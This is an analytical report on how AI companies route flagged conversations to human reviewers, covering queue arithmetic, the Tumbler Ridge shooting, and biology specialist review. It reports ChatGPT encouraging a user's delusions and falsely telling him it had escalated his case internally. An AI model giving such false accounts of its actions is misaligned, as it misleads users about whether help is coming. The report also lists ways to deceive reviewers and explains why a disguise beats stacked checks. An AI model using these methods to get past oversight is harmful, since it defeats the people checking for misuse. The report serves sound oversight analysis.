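# Human expert review of flagged AI outputs, and how reviewers fail or are deceived

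## How expert review of AI outputs works and the numbers it faces

Companies that run large AI models use software to flag conversations that may involve serious harm, such as work on a biological weapon or a planned attack. People then assess the flagged conversations. Some are generalists who know the company's rules. Others are expert reviewers with specialist knowledge of fields such as virology or threat assessment, who decide or recommend what to do. Airports, hospitals, insurers and social media platforms have long paired screening with human judgement in a similar way.

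A reviewer can mistake a harmless case for a dangerous one (a false positive) or a dangerous case for a harmless one (a miss). Misses matter most when the reviewer is the last check before harm can occur.

### The route of one flag

Suppose a user asks a chatbot a series of questions about growing a virus in a laboratory. A classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts text into permitted and suspect, scores the exchange. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a design with two stages. First, a probe that uses little compute screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity. A stronger classifier then evaluates only the exchanges that look suspicious, considering the question and answer together.

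If the flag goes to a person, a first reviewer reads the conversation around the flagged passage and may look at the account's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, act on it, or escalate the case to a more senior or more specialised colleague. According to Microsoft's *How review works*, reviewers who need more information may question whoever reported the content or ask subject matter experts. Cases can also go outside the company, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others. Many flags never reach a person. The social network X sends some flags to reviewers and lets software act on others, depending on the model's past accuracy.

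The decision may be a warning, a suspension, a ban or nothing. Review is useful only if it changes something. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but the response never removed the error. Most of the checking was done by programs, but a human queue can fail in the same way if flags pile up and nobody has the time or authority to act on them.

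Users can appeal a ban. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. In the previous half-year, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to about 11%. The bans cover every breach of Anthropic's terms, including use from an unsupported country, so they don't show how common dangerous use is. Bans in the first half of 2026 averaged about 63,000 a day. Spending five minutes reading each case would occupy about 875 people, so software presumably made most of these decisions with little or no human reading beforehand. Even the appeals strain the system at times, and Anthropic has told banned users that replies are taking longer than normal.

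Appeals also correct only wrongful bans, because users have no reason to complain when a reviewer mistakenly clears their dangerous conversations.

### Before release and afterwards

In a live chat, software does the checks before release because people are far too slow. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers flagged any request they linked to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities. Those requests went to a weaker model instead, and the user saw a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and involved no reviewer. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a milder intervention, adding instructions that steer the model's answer, and a stronger one for a narrow set of cases, stopping the model from answering.

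Human review usually happens after the user already has the answer. The reviewer can close the account, alert someone or help to improve the filter, but cannot take the answer back. Review is still useful at that point because a serious attempt at misuse tends to need more than one answer. Some misuse also becomes visible only across many requests, which is the reason Anthropic gives for keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days.

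What happens to an unreviewed case depends on where the check takes place. If software has blocked the answer, it stays blocked, and delay harms legitimate users. If the answer has gone out and the flag is waiting in a queue, the user can carry on unless the company suspends the account in the meantime, so delay helps dangerous users. If no flag appeared, the conversation is treated in practice as harmless. OpenAI brings human experts into its work against child sexual abuse only when a classifier flags potential abuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which applies to business customers whose conversations were previously not retained, bars staff from reading stored conversations by default. A small set of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled and logged path, for instance after a flag, and the system deletes nearly everything else after 30 days.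 For consumer accounts, Anthropic may keep a conversation that its systems have flagged as a violation for up to two years. Conversations that the classifier misses are therefore usually never reviewed, because they are soon deleted.

For some customers, the AI company's own staff no longer review flagged content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises certain business customers that its staff will not see their content even after a flag, except for images of suspected child sexual abuse. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of the alert, though a customer who wants to appeal can choose to share more. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar scheme in September 2026, which sends flags straight to the customer's own staff. As of November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy also let eligible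 customers use its newest general model without data retention for a transitional period, though real-time classifiers still ran on all their traffic. A bank's security team probably knows better than Anthropic whether an odd burst of activity means a stolen password, but its review is a much weaker check on misuse by the bank's own management.

### What a person adds, and how to deceive one

OpenAI says it keeps people in the process because automated systems may pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". When Anthropic announced its scheme for businesses, it said human review had the practical benefits of confirming real misuse and clearing false positives.

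A classifier has trouble judging biology questions on its own because a technical question could look much the same whether or not the person asking means well. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples: making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it is meant to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. Judging intent depends on who is asking, why, and what else they have asked. A virologist reading the whole exchange may notice that the questions do not fit the project the user describes.

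An older Anthropic statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, described queuing human reviews to audit the company's automated systems and settle edge cases. Reviewers' verdicts then become the standard for judging the classifier, so a mistake they make consistently can also distort the classifier's score.

The weak point is that much of the evidence about intent comes from the person under suspicion. Anthropic wrote in the same post on biology that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. This is one kind of social engineering, which means getting a person to grant access, information or approval by deceiving, pressuring or bribing them. The main forms are:

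- Impersonation: posing as someone the reviewer trusts, such as a police officer or a colleague.
- False purpose: giving a legitimate reason for a request that has another aim.
- Urgency: claiming that delay will cause harm, so that the reviewer skips a check.
- Slow trust-building: behaving honestly and usefully for a long time before the dishonest request.
- Harassment: wearing the reviewer down with complaints, abuse or threats.
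- Bribery: paying someone who has access to approve or disclose something.

Someone who lies about their purpose may fool a classifier as well as a human reviewer. Harassment and bribery need a human target, so a company that adds a reviewer gains human judgement but also gives attackers another way to get past its checks.

### An invented queue

In their accounts of their review processes, OpenAI and Anthropic don't say how many reviewers they have, how long reviewers spend on a case or what share of dangerous cases they miss. The figures in this example are therefore invented, but the arithmetic would be the same with real ones.

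Suppose people have 10 million biology conversations a day with a chatbot, and 10 of them are dangerous. The base rate, meaning the share of all conversations that are dangerous, is one in a million. Suppose also that a classifier catches 95% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. 95% of 10 is 9.5, and 0.1% of the other 9,999,990 is about 10,000, so even with a classifier this accurate, only 9 or 10 of the roughly 10,000 flags in the day's queue are real.

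At five minutes each, a day's flags take about 833 hours to review. A reviewer who spends six hours a day reviewing gets through 72 flags, so the company needs about 139 reviewers every day, including weekends. Each reviewer sees a dangerous conversation about once every 15 working days. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect), so suppose the reviewers catch 70% of the dangerous conversations they see. The classifier and reviewers together then catch 0.95 × 0.70, or about 66%, of all dangerous conversations. On an average day, the classifier misses 0.5 and the reviewers miss 2.85, for a total of 3.35.

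The general formula is short. With *N* conversations, base rate *b*, classifier catch rate *c*, false-positive rate *f* and *m* minutes per case, the reviewing time in minutes is

*N* × [*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*] × *m*.

When *b* is tiny, this is very nearly *N* × *f* × *m*, which does not include the dangerous cases. If their number rose tenfold, from 10 a day to 100, the queue would grow by about 86 flags in 10,000. A manager watching the length of the queue would probably not notice.

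| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | Minutes per case | Flags a day (about) | Reviewers needed | Real cases among the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 100,000 | 1,389 | 1 in 10,500 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 10,000 | 139 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.01% | 5 | 1,000 | 14 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 10,000 | 56 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 15 | 10,000 | 417 | 1 in 1,050 |

Staffing depends equally on the false-positive rate and the minutes per case, because the workload is their product. The false-positive rate still matters more, partly because it can change far more. Anthropic's early classifiers raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%, and the newer system refused 0.05% of them in a month of real traffic. At those rates, the invented queue would need 528 and 70 reviewers respectively, though the comparison is loose because Anthropic counted refused queries, not conversations sent to people. A lower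 false-positive rate also makes real cases less rare in the queue, which should help reviewers notice them.

Shortening reviews does not make real problems less rare, and it probably makes reviewers miss more of them. If cutting review time from five minutes to two lowered the reviewers' catch rate from 70% to 50%, the company would need 83 fewer reviewers a day, but the combined catch rate would fall below 48%.

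A company can lower its false-positive rate by using a better classifier or by raising the score at which the existing one flags a conversation, but raising the score also lets more dangerous conversations pass unflagged. Suppose a stricter threshold halves the queue and drops the classifier's catch rate from 95% to 80%. The same staff can now spend ten minutes on each case instead of five, but they would have to catch 83% of the dangerous conversations that reach them, up from 70%, for the company to catch as many overall as before.

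Anthropic instead chose to over-flag with Fable 5. It launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that most of the people affected were harmless. In August 2026 it announced a change that cut biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. Over-flagging was practical because software handled each flag and users still got an answer from the weaker model. If people had needed to read 5% of 10 million conversations, the company would have needed nearly 7,000 reviewers. Human review makes more sense where a mistake would do serious harm, as with a lasting ban or a report to the police.

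### When volume outgrows the reviewers

Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that the EU's AI Act, the main US risk-management framework for AI and ordinary deployment guidelines all assume that reviewers have the capacity to scrutinise what they approve. Naito defines the load on reviewers as the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs. If that load grows by a percentage each year while hiring adds a fixed number of people, it eventually exceeds what the staff can handle. With load growing 30% a year and no other hiring, doubling the staff delays that point by 2.6 years, and a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by 11.4 years.

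Naito's model is theoretical, uses assumed growth rates, and is meant for patent offices, courts and peer review. An AI company is in a somewhat better position because it sets its own flagging threshold and can shrink the queue overnight, though it then misses more of the outputs it should catch. The point about growth still applies. Cutting the false positive rate from 0.38% to 0.05% is a 7.6-fold reduction, which traffic growth of 30% a year would cancel out in just under eight years, or in about three if traffic doubled every year.

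Reviewers can be overloaded without a visible backlog. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners with fewer hours per application search less and grant more, and that the patents they grant are less often valid. Naito also reports an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at two leading computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI had probably made up, and expert reviewers had passed all of these papers. If people reviewing flagged outputs respond to pressure in the same way, the queue will look manageable, because dismissing a flag is the quickest way to clear it.

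Reviewing can also frustrate the reviewers. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift in which experts stop doing a task themselves and start overseeing a machine that does it. In the study, four groups of three people from psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student test answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to check borderline cases or look for the kinds of error the system was prone to. A study of twelve people checking test marks is weak evidence about reviewing weapons queries, and reviewers of flagged conversations may not be allowed to skip the dull ones. But reading 72 conversations a day, nearly all of them harmless, does sound like the sort of work the participants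 disliked.

Human review also takes time that the user, or a potential victim, may not have. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of content moderation on large platforms under EU law, links manual moderation with longer delays and automation with faster, more uniform enforcement.

### When one disguise fools both layers

In the invented queue, the classifier misses 5% of dangerous conversations and reviewers miss 30% of the ones it flags, so together they miss about 34%. Reviewers never see what the classifier missed, so the company stops a dangerous conversation only if the classifier flags it and a reviewer recognizes the danger. Multiplying the two miss rates to get 1.5% is therefore a mistake.

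Multiplying the miss rates of review layers gives the overall miss rate only if every layer examines every case, any layer can stop a case, and the layers fail independently. If they don't fail independently, the chance that layers A and B both miss a case is the chance that A misses it times the chance that B misses it *given that A did*. That second chance can be close to one if whatever fooled A also fools B.

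Adding reviewers helps less when they all miss the same conversations. If a company's reviewers each miss 30% of dangerous conversations, it might have two people read each flagged conversation and let either one stop it. Only 9% (30% × 30%) would get through if their misses were independent. But suppose 20 of every 100 dangerous conversations carry a cover story that nobody can detect from the text, and each reviewer independently misses one in eight of the other 80. Each reviewer still misses 30 in 100, but together they miss all 20 of the well-disguised conversations and about one of the others, so 21% get through. A third reviewer lowers that to just over 20%, and no number of reviewers can bring it below 20%. If people who are better at disguise are also better at causing harm, the conversations that get through are also the most worrying ones.

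An extra layer helps to the extent that it catches cases the other layers miss. Anthropic found that its two detectors, a probe of the model's internal activity and a classifier that reads the text, each caught things the other did not. A human reviewer who reads the same text as the classifier, and believes the same stated purpose, adds less than the reviewer's own catch rate suggests. Reviewers can add more by bringing in information from outside the conversation through independent verification, which means checking a claim through a channel that the person making it does not control. For example, a reviewer can call a university on its published number to ask whether the researcher works there. At half an hour per call, checking all 10,000 flags this way would take more than 800 people a day, so a company can do it only for the few cases that a first reviewer already finds suspicious.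 A good cover story is designed to avoid raising that suspicion.

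## OpenAI's reviewers and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, whom police later identified as the attacker in the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI staff read what she had written, and the company closed the account but did not tell the police. More accurate software or more attentive reviewers would probably not have changed that, because the failure came after staff had seen the material.

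### From the flag to the apology

The firmest description of what happened at OpenAI in June 2025 comes from a letter that its vice president of global policy sent on 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the user's account, and human reviewers then considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI decided that she had broken the rules and banned her, but O'Leary wrote that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

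According to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed her messages. Some saw them as a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers declined. O'Leary's letter confirms the review and its outcome but does not mention a disagreement or name who decided, so the account of managers overruling worried staff rests on the Journal's reporting. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the newspaper that the threshold was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

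On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people and wounded at least 25. Police found the attacker dead at the scene, apparently from a self-inflicted injury. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after learning of the attack. The public learned of the earlier ban about ten days after the attack, from the Journal's story and others such as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Canadian ministers met the company on 24 February, and O'Leary's letter followed two days later.

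O'Leary also disclosed in the letter that Van Rootselaar had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but the company found this account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public, and then passed it to the police. O'Leary did not say when Van Rootselaar opened the account or what she used it for.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the community on 24 April, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". Four days later the company published a general post on how it handles threats of violence. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised the post for not mentioning Tumbler Ridge or any other specific act of violence associated with ChatGPT.

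### Where the check failed

OpenAI's threshold for a report required a risk to be both credible and imminent. A risk is credible if there is good reason to believe the person is serious, and imminent if the harm is close. Read literally, the rule would not have called for a report even if a reviewer in June 2025 had somehow known that Van Rootselaar would attack a school the following February, because the attack was still months away. An imminence test works for emergencies, such as a user who writes that they are on their way to someone's house with a weapon, but it works much less well when a person's interest in violence takes months to become an attack.

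The rule also seems to have worked better for catching people who spell out their plans. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, to allow for users who pose a risk without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of an attack, which suggests reviewers had previously looked for those details. Public descriptions of Van Rootselaar's messages mention scenarios but no named target or date. Such messages could come from someone writing a thriller, someone with intrusive thoughts or someone preparing to kill, and a reviewer who needs to see a plan before acting will treat all three alike.

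It is less clear who had the authority to decide. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a "small team" that reviews users planning to harm others and can act on its own authority, including by banning them. According to The Decoder, human reviewers can bring in the police when there is an immediate risk of serious physical harm. Yet in the Journal's account, the employees who wanted to call the police had to persuade senior managers first. The managers may have applied the threshold as written. Still, disagreement among a dozen people who read the same messages is a sign that the case was close to the threshold, and nothing in the reported procedure made use of that disagreement. A company could, for instance, require an outside opinion whenever a set number of reviewers want to refer a case to the police.

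Reviewers also lacked evidence that existed elsewhere. Van Rootselaar had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox and joined online discussions about gun enthusiasts' videos. OpenAI's staff presumably knew nothing of this, and they had not connected her to the second account. Police can ask several companies for records, check whether someone has access to guns and talk to the family. If a firm requires strong evidence before it calls the police, its reviewers must often establish facts that only the police could find out. This is a reason to treat a referral as a request for independent verification, which should require less evidence than an accusation.

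Without a referral, the ban became the last safeguard. A ban works against someone who needs the chatbot to cause harm, such as a fraudster who uses it to write messages, but someone with access to guns can cause harm without it. A ban also stops the company from seeing what the person is thinking, unless it detects them when they return.

OpenAI may have had another chance to refer the account before the attack. O'Leary wrote in late February that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", and that under the new protocol it would refer the account it had banned in June. If those dates are right, at least part of the looser rule was probably in place before 10 February, when the company already had a case on file that met it. O'Leary did not mention reviewing old bans. OpenAI could have kept such a review small by limiting it to cases where staff had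 considered calling the police and decided against it. When a company loosens its referral rule, some of its earlier decisions are wrong by the new standard, and the users involved may still be dangerous.

The original decision is hard to judge because OpenAI has not said how many other users wrote similar things in June 2025 and never hurt anyone. Leaving this case unreported looks like poor judgement if there were five such users, but less so if there were 5,000, since little may have set it apart. The employees who wanted to call the police were right about Van Rootselaar, but outsiders cannot tell how often the same employees raised alarms about harmless users. No one knows what the Canadian police would have done with a report eight months before the attack.

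### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary's letter contains several commitments, and they differ in how much they have to do with what went wrong.

| Change in the February 2026 letter | Would it have mattered in June 2025? |
|---|---|
| Criteria no longer depend on a stated target, means and timing | Yes: OpenAI says it would now refer the account |
| Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases | Possibly, since staff reportedly disagreed |
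| Stronger detection of banned users who return | Possibly, depending on when the second account opened and what was in it |
| Direct contacts with Canadian police | No: OpenAI made no referral for them to speed up |
| Periodic checks on the thresholds of the flagging software | No: the software flagged the account |
| Local helplines for users in distress | Unclear |

In an account published in April, OpenAI says that after the first review of a flag, it investigates "a limited subset" of cases, those with signs of serious real-world harm, more deeply and rates their overall risk using structured criteria. It may then refer a case to the police, but it says that most enforcement, including bans for violence, stays between the company and the user.

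The April text still requires an "imminent and credible risk", as before, but is less strict about what counts as evidence of one. OpenAI says the June 2025 account would now meet this standard. Either the messages contained signs that violence would happen soon, or reviewers now interpret "imminent" broadly enough to include an attack eight months away. In the second case, the word barely limits which cases qualify, and a reviewer who takes it literally could repeat the original decision. OpenAI also doesn't say who makes the final decision, or whether an expert who favours a referral can be overruled.

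In October OpenAI added milder steps that do not depend on a reviewer choosing between banning a user and notifying the police. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone appears fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. ChatGPT will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks, and will give teenagers less practical information about weapons and security systems even when nothing suggests violent intent. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their child's account over violence.

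Involving a parent is a much less serious step than involving the police, so a company can do it on weaker evidence. However, the alert only works for minors with linked accounts, and Van Rootselaar was 18 by the time of the attack. The alert also has to reach the parent. OpenAI's April account describes a similar arrangement for teenagers in acute distress, in which software and trained reviewers detect the signs and the company may then notify the parents. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that found those alerts had failed.

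### Two referrals a day

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or just over two a day. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to specific people, how many led to an arrest or charge, how many it had made in earlier quarters, or how many users or conversations the cases came from. The figure shows that OpenAI now refers cases to law enforcement fairly regularly, but not how often it is right to do so or how many people like Van Rootselaar it still leaves unreported.

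OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories as support. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, accused of discussing plans over two months to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. If he was held continuously, he was arrested around 20 June, so OpenAI made this referral before the quarter it was reporting on. The other story was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida.

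The defence lawyer in the Brazilian case argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Leaving out the replies could mislead police in any referral, because a violent message can read very differently if the chatbot had proposed a crime story two messages earlier, or had spent an hour agreeing with the user's suspicions about their family. Police who receive only the user's messages can't check them against the full conversation, as OpenAI's own reviewers are supposed to do.

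Anthropic is in the same position as OpenAI. An arrest in Florida in October 2026 followed a flag on a conversation with its model, Claude.

OpenAI made 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such material, between January and June 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. That is about 700 a day, compared with two a day for the police referrals OpenAI announced in October. The two numbers measure different things, and an abuse image is much easier to identify than an intention. US law also requires companies to report the images, and the reports go to a specialised body that can sort them before the police get involved. For threats of violence, OpenAI sets its own threshold, and each referral goes straight to the police. A clearing house staffed by threat assessors might let companies report on weaker evidence without sending officers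 to every address, but it would need enough staff to handle the volume.

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, with new editions every six months. The company has promised anonymised examples, "relevant data" and an account of how well its safeguards work. According to Rijo, it has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of bans or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically. The most informative data would be the number of cases that reached the in-depth investigation but did not lead to a referral, and what was later learned about those users. The Tumbler Ridge case came to light because the attacker's name was in the news and OpenAI searched for it. If a user who was not referred commits a less prominent crime, or one in a country where the press does not name suspects, the missed referral could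 easily go unnoticed.

### Too few readers, and flags with no reader

The number of people who do this work is hard to establish. OpenAI has called the group that reviews planned harm to others a "small team", and in a post about The New York Times's demand for user data, it said that in the future only serious misuse and critical risks may reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". The company means this partly as reassurance, since fewer readers means more privacy. But Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

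None of these descriptions gives a headcount, a backlog or a typical waiting time. If about a dozen employees really discussed a single account, the Tumbler Ridge case suggests that a borderline case takes far more than the five minutes assumed in the invented queue. A team that is already behind has a strong reason to settle such cases quickly, but there is no evidence that workload affected the decision in June 2025.

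When many people read chats, it can also seem that the chats are checked for danger more closely than they are. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to show that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some containing sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models. This work is separate from safety review, so users lose some privacy without gaining a reviewer whose job is to notice that they are in trouble.

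Before OpenAI understood how many users were having disturbing conversations, its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. A person in a delusional crisis could therefore talk to ChatGPT for weeks without fitting any category that would send the conversation to a reviewer.

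Allan Brooks did so in May 2025, a month before the flag on Van Rootselaar's account. For nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet, that the fate of the world depended on him, and that signals from his future self showed he could not die. Adler (2025), who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed the full transcripts of more than a million words with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in the conversation.

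That result shows that OpenAI had the means to detect the problem, but not that the tools flagged the messages while Brooks was chatting or that a person received the flags. The tools flagged the chatbot's messages, and Brooks himself intended no harm. In a review process designed to find dangerous users, a reviewer checking for violations by the user could have read his side of the chat and correctly dismissed the case while the model continued to reinforce his delusion.

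When Brooks realised what had happened, he tried to report it through the chat itself. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" for review by OpenAI. When Brooks asked whether this was true, ChatGPT said it was and added that his distress automatically triggered a critical moderation flag. Adler describes these as false promises. They could do real damage, because a user who believes that staff are already looking at the case has less reason to contact them another way.

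The flag in the Tumbler Ridge case reached people, so the question is what they should have been allowed to do with it. This differs from the Brooks case, where more reviewers would have helped only if OpenAI had also sent them the flags.

### How low should the threshold be?

The case for a lower threshold for reporting users to police is partly that a missed attack can kill many people, whereas many wrongful reports will end with a phone call or a short visit. Police can also discover things that reviewers cannot, as the Roblox activity suggests. OpenAI has accepted part of this case by saying that it would now refer the June 2025 account to police.

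The number of harmless people a lower threshold would affect depends on how common the warning signs are among people who never attack anyone. As an invented example, suppose software flags 10,000 users for violent content in one year, and 10 of them will go on to attack someone. A hundred of the flagged users name a target, a method or a time, and five of them are future attackers. Another 1,000 describe worrying scenarios without a plan, and four of them are future attackers. The last attacker is among the remaining 8,900.

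| Whom the company reports | Reports | Attackers reported | Harmless people reported | Harmless people per extra attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users with a stated plan | 100 | 5 | 95 | 19 |
| Also users with worrying scenarios | 1,100 | 9 | 1,091 | 249 |
| Everyone flagged for violence | 10,000 | 10 | 9,990 | 8,899 |

Loosening the reporting rule once nearly doubles the number of attackers reported, with 249 more reports about harmless people for each additional attacker. Loosening it again leads to reports about one more attacker and almost 9,000 more harmless people. So the argument for catching cases like Van Rootselaar's does not justify reporting every violent conversation.

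Reporting an attacker is also not the same as stopping one. Let *p* be the share of a group who will attack, *s* the chance that a report prevents the attack, *H* the harm of an attack and *h* the harm of a wrongful report. Reporting the group does more good than harm if

*p* × *s* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *h*.

In the middle group *p* is 0.004. If police prevent one attack in four, reporting makes sense when an attack is at least 996 times as bad as a wrongful report. Most people would probably say a mass shooting is that much worse than a polite phone call. The answer could change if a wrongful report means armed officers at the door of someone in a mental health crisis, or weeks in a cell. If the Brazilian farmer is innocent, as his lawyer says, he spent 54 days in custody because of a mistaken referral. Much depends on what the police do with a report, which the AI company does not control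 and which will vary between the countries where it has users.

The formula also leaves out the effects on users who are never reported. OpenAI acknowledged in its April post that people bring fear, anger, fiction and questions about the news to ChatGPT. Some will stop writing dark passages if they expect that one may lead to a police visit. Novelists and historians would lose a useful tool. People with violent thoughts they do not want to act on would lose a place to talk about them and a chance that the chatbot directs them to help. OpenAI would lose the kind of signal that led it to Van Rootselaar. It has published no evidence on the size of these effects. They could outweigh the direct harm of wrongful reports, or they could be small, since many users may never learn where the threshold is.

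Stronger privacy protections could also make review harder. In its post about the New York Times dispute, OpenAI said that its long-term plans include encrypting messages on the user's device so that nobody else could read them, "even OpenAI". Fully automated systems would decide which cases reached the small review team. This would protect the great majority of users from curious staff, hackers and lawyers. But software would also make more of the decision that people got wrong in June 2025, and reviewers could have less context for judging whether a violent scenario is a story or a plan, depending on how much of a flagged conversation they could read.

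## Specialists who review flagged biology requests and DNA orders

The OpenAI staff who read Van Rootselaar's messages could see why they were worrying without special training. Flagged biology requests are harder to judge because honest and dangerous questions can look alike, and a general moderator is unlikely to know which details in the answer matter. AI companies therefore use biologists at several points, and they loosen the restrictions for some users after checking who they are. Companies that make DNA to order have dealt with the same problem since the mid-2000s, and outsiders have tested how well their checks work.

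### What a biologist adds

Biological weapons need much the same materials and technology as medicine, public health and agriculture, according to *Responsible AI in biotechnology* (2025). A reviewer therefore learns little from the mention of a dangerous organism. The reviewer has to judge whether an answer would get someone past a difficult step or only repeats a textbook, which requires knowing which steps are difficult. A general moderator is more likely to react to alarming words, and may block a student who names a notorious germ but approve a dull technical question that poses more risk.

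OpenAI had a similar problem when it recruited red teamers, who try to break a model's safety measures so that the company can fix them. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), most expert red teamers know too little about biological risk to judge whether an answer is harmful, and most biologists have no experience of exploiting a model's weaknesses. OpenAI puts the two together in teams for its most sophisticated tests. Review probably needs a similar pairing. A virologist can tell whether a laboratory protocol is dangerous, but laboratory work doesn't teach people to recognise a false identity. A fraud investigator might recognise one but be unable to understand the protocol.

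Specialists may also not know enough to judge a request. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported a test of Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. Anthropic asked it to design proteins that bind to chosen targets in the body, an early step in making many drugs. Two outside organisations tested the designs in the laboratory, and nearly half worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15%. A reviewer cannot run such tests in an afternoon, and reading a design may not reveal what the molecule does. For the most advanced requests, even a good biologist may have to rely on the requester's stated identity and purpose, which may be false.

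Teran recounts in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* that OpenAI concluded someone trying to make a biological weapon with a chatbot's help would probably have to keep asking questions for weeks or months. So a reviewer who misses the first worrying exchange may get several more chances, provided that someone looks at the account's flags together instead of clearing them one by one.

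### The published layers

In its 2025 post on biology, OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse openly harmful requests. For dual-use requests, which could serve good or bad ends, it trains them to offer general insight without step-by-step laboratory help. Monitors cover every product that runs its frontier models and block answers that look unsafe. A block also starts an automated review, and a person joins "when needed", a condition OpenAI does not define. The possible consequences are much the same as for other flags, up to a police report in egregious cases.

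Teran, who advises the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security charity, describes how OpenAI handled biological content in ChatGPT Agent, a system that browses the web and carries out long tasks. OpenAI sorted the content into three colours. It blocked red content, which has no legitimate purpose, and usually let green content through as basic science. Yellow content could be dangerous but might have a proper scientific use, so it typically got only a general answer. Specialists are most useful on yellow content. Because the model already answers these questions vaguely, reviewers have little to decide about any one answer, and their harder job is to work out what the user is trying to do.

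Anthropic also uses experts earlier in the process, to improve the written rules its biology classifier follows. These rules, called a "constitution", separate permitted content from protected content. In the summer of 2026 it rewrote them with feedback from experts inside and outside the company, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use research content. This uses scarce experts efficiently, because a biologist who improves one rule affects every later request without reading any of them. But the rules can't account for individual circumstances. The revised classifier still blocks some content that Anthropic considers very likely harmless, along with professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so a working virologist with an honest question gets an answer from Opus 5, the less capable model.

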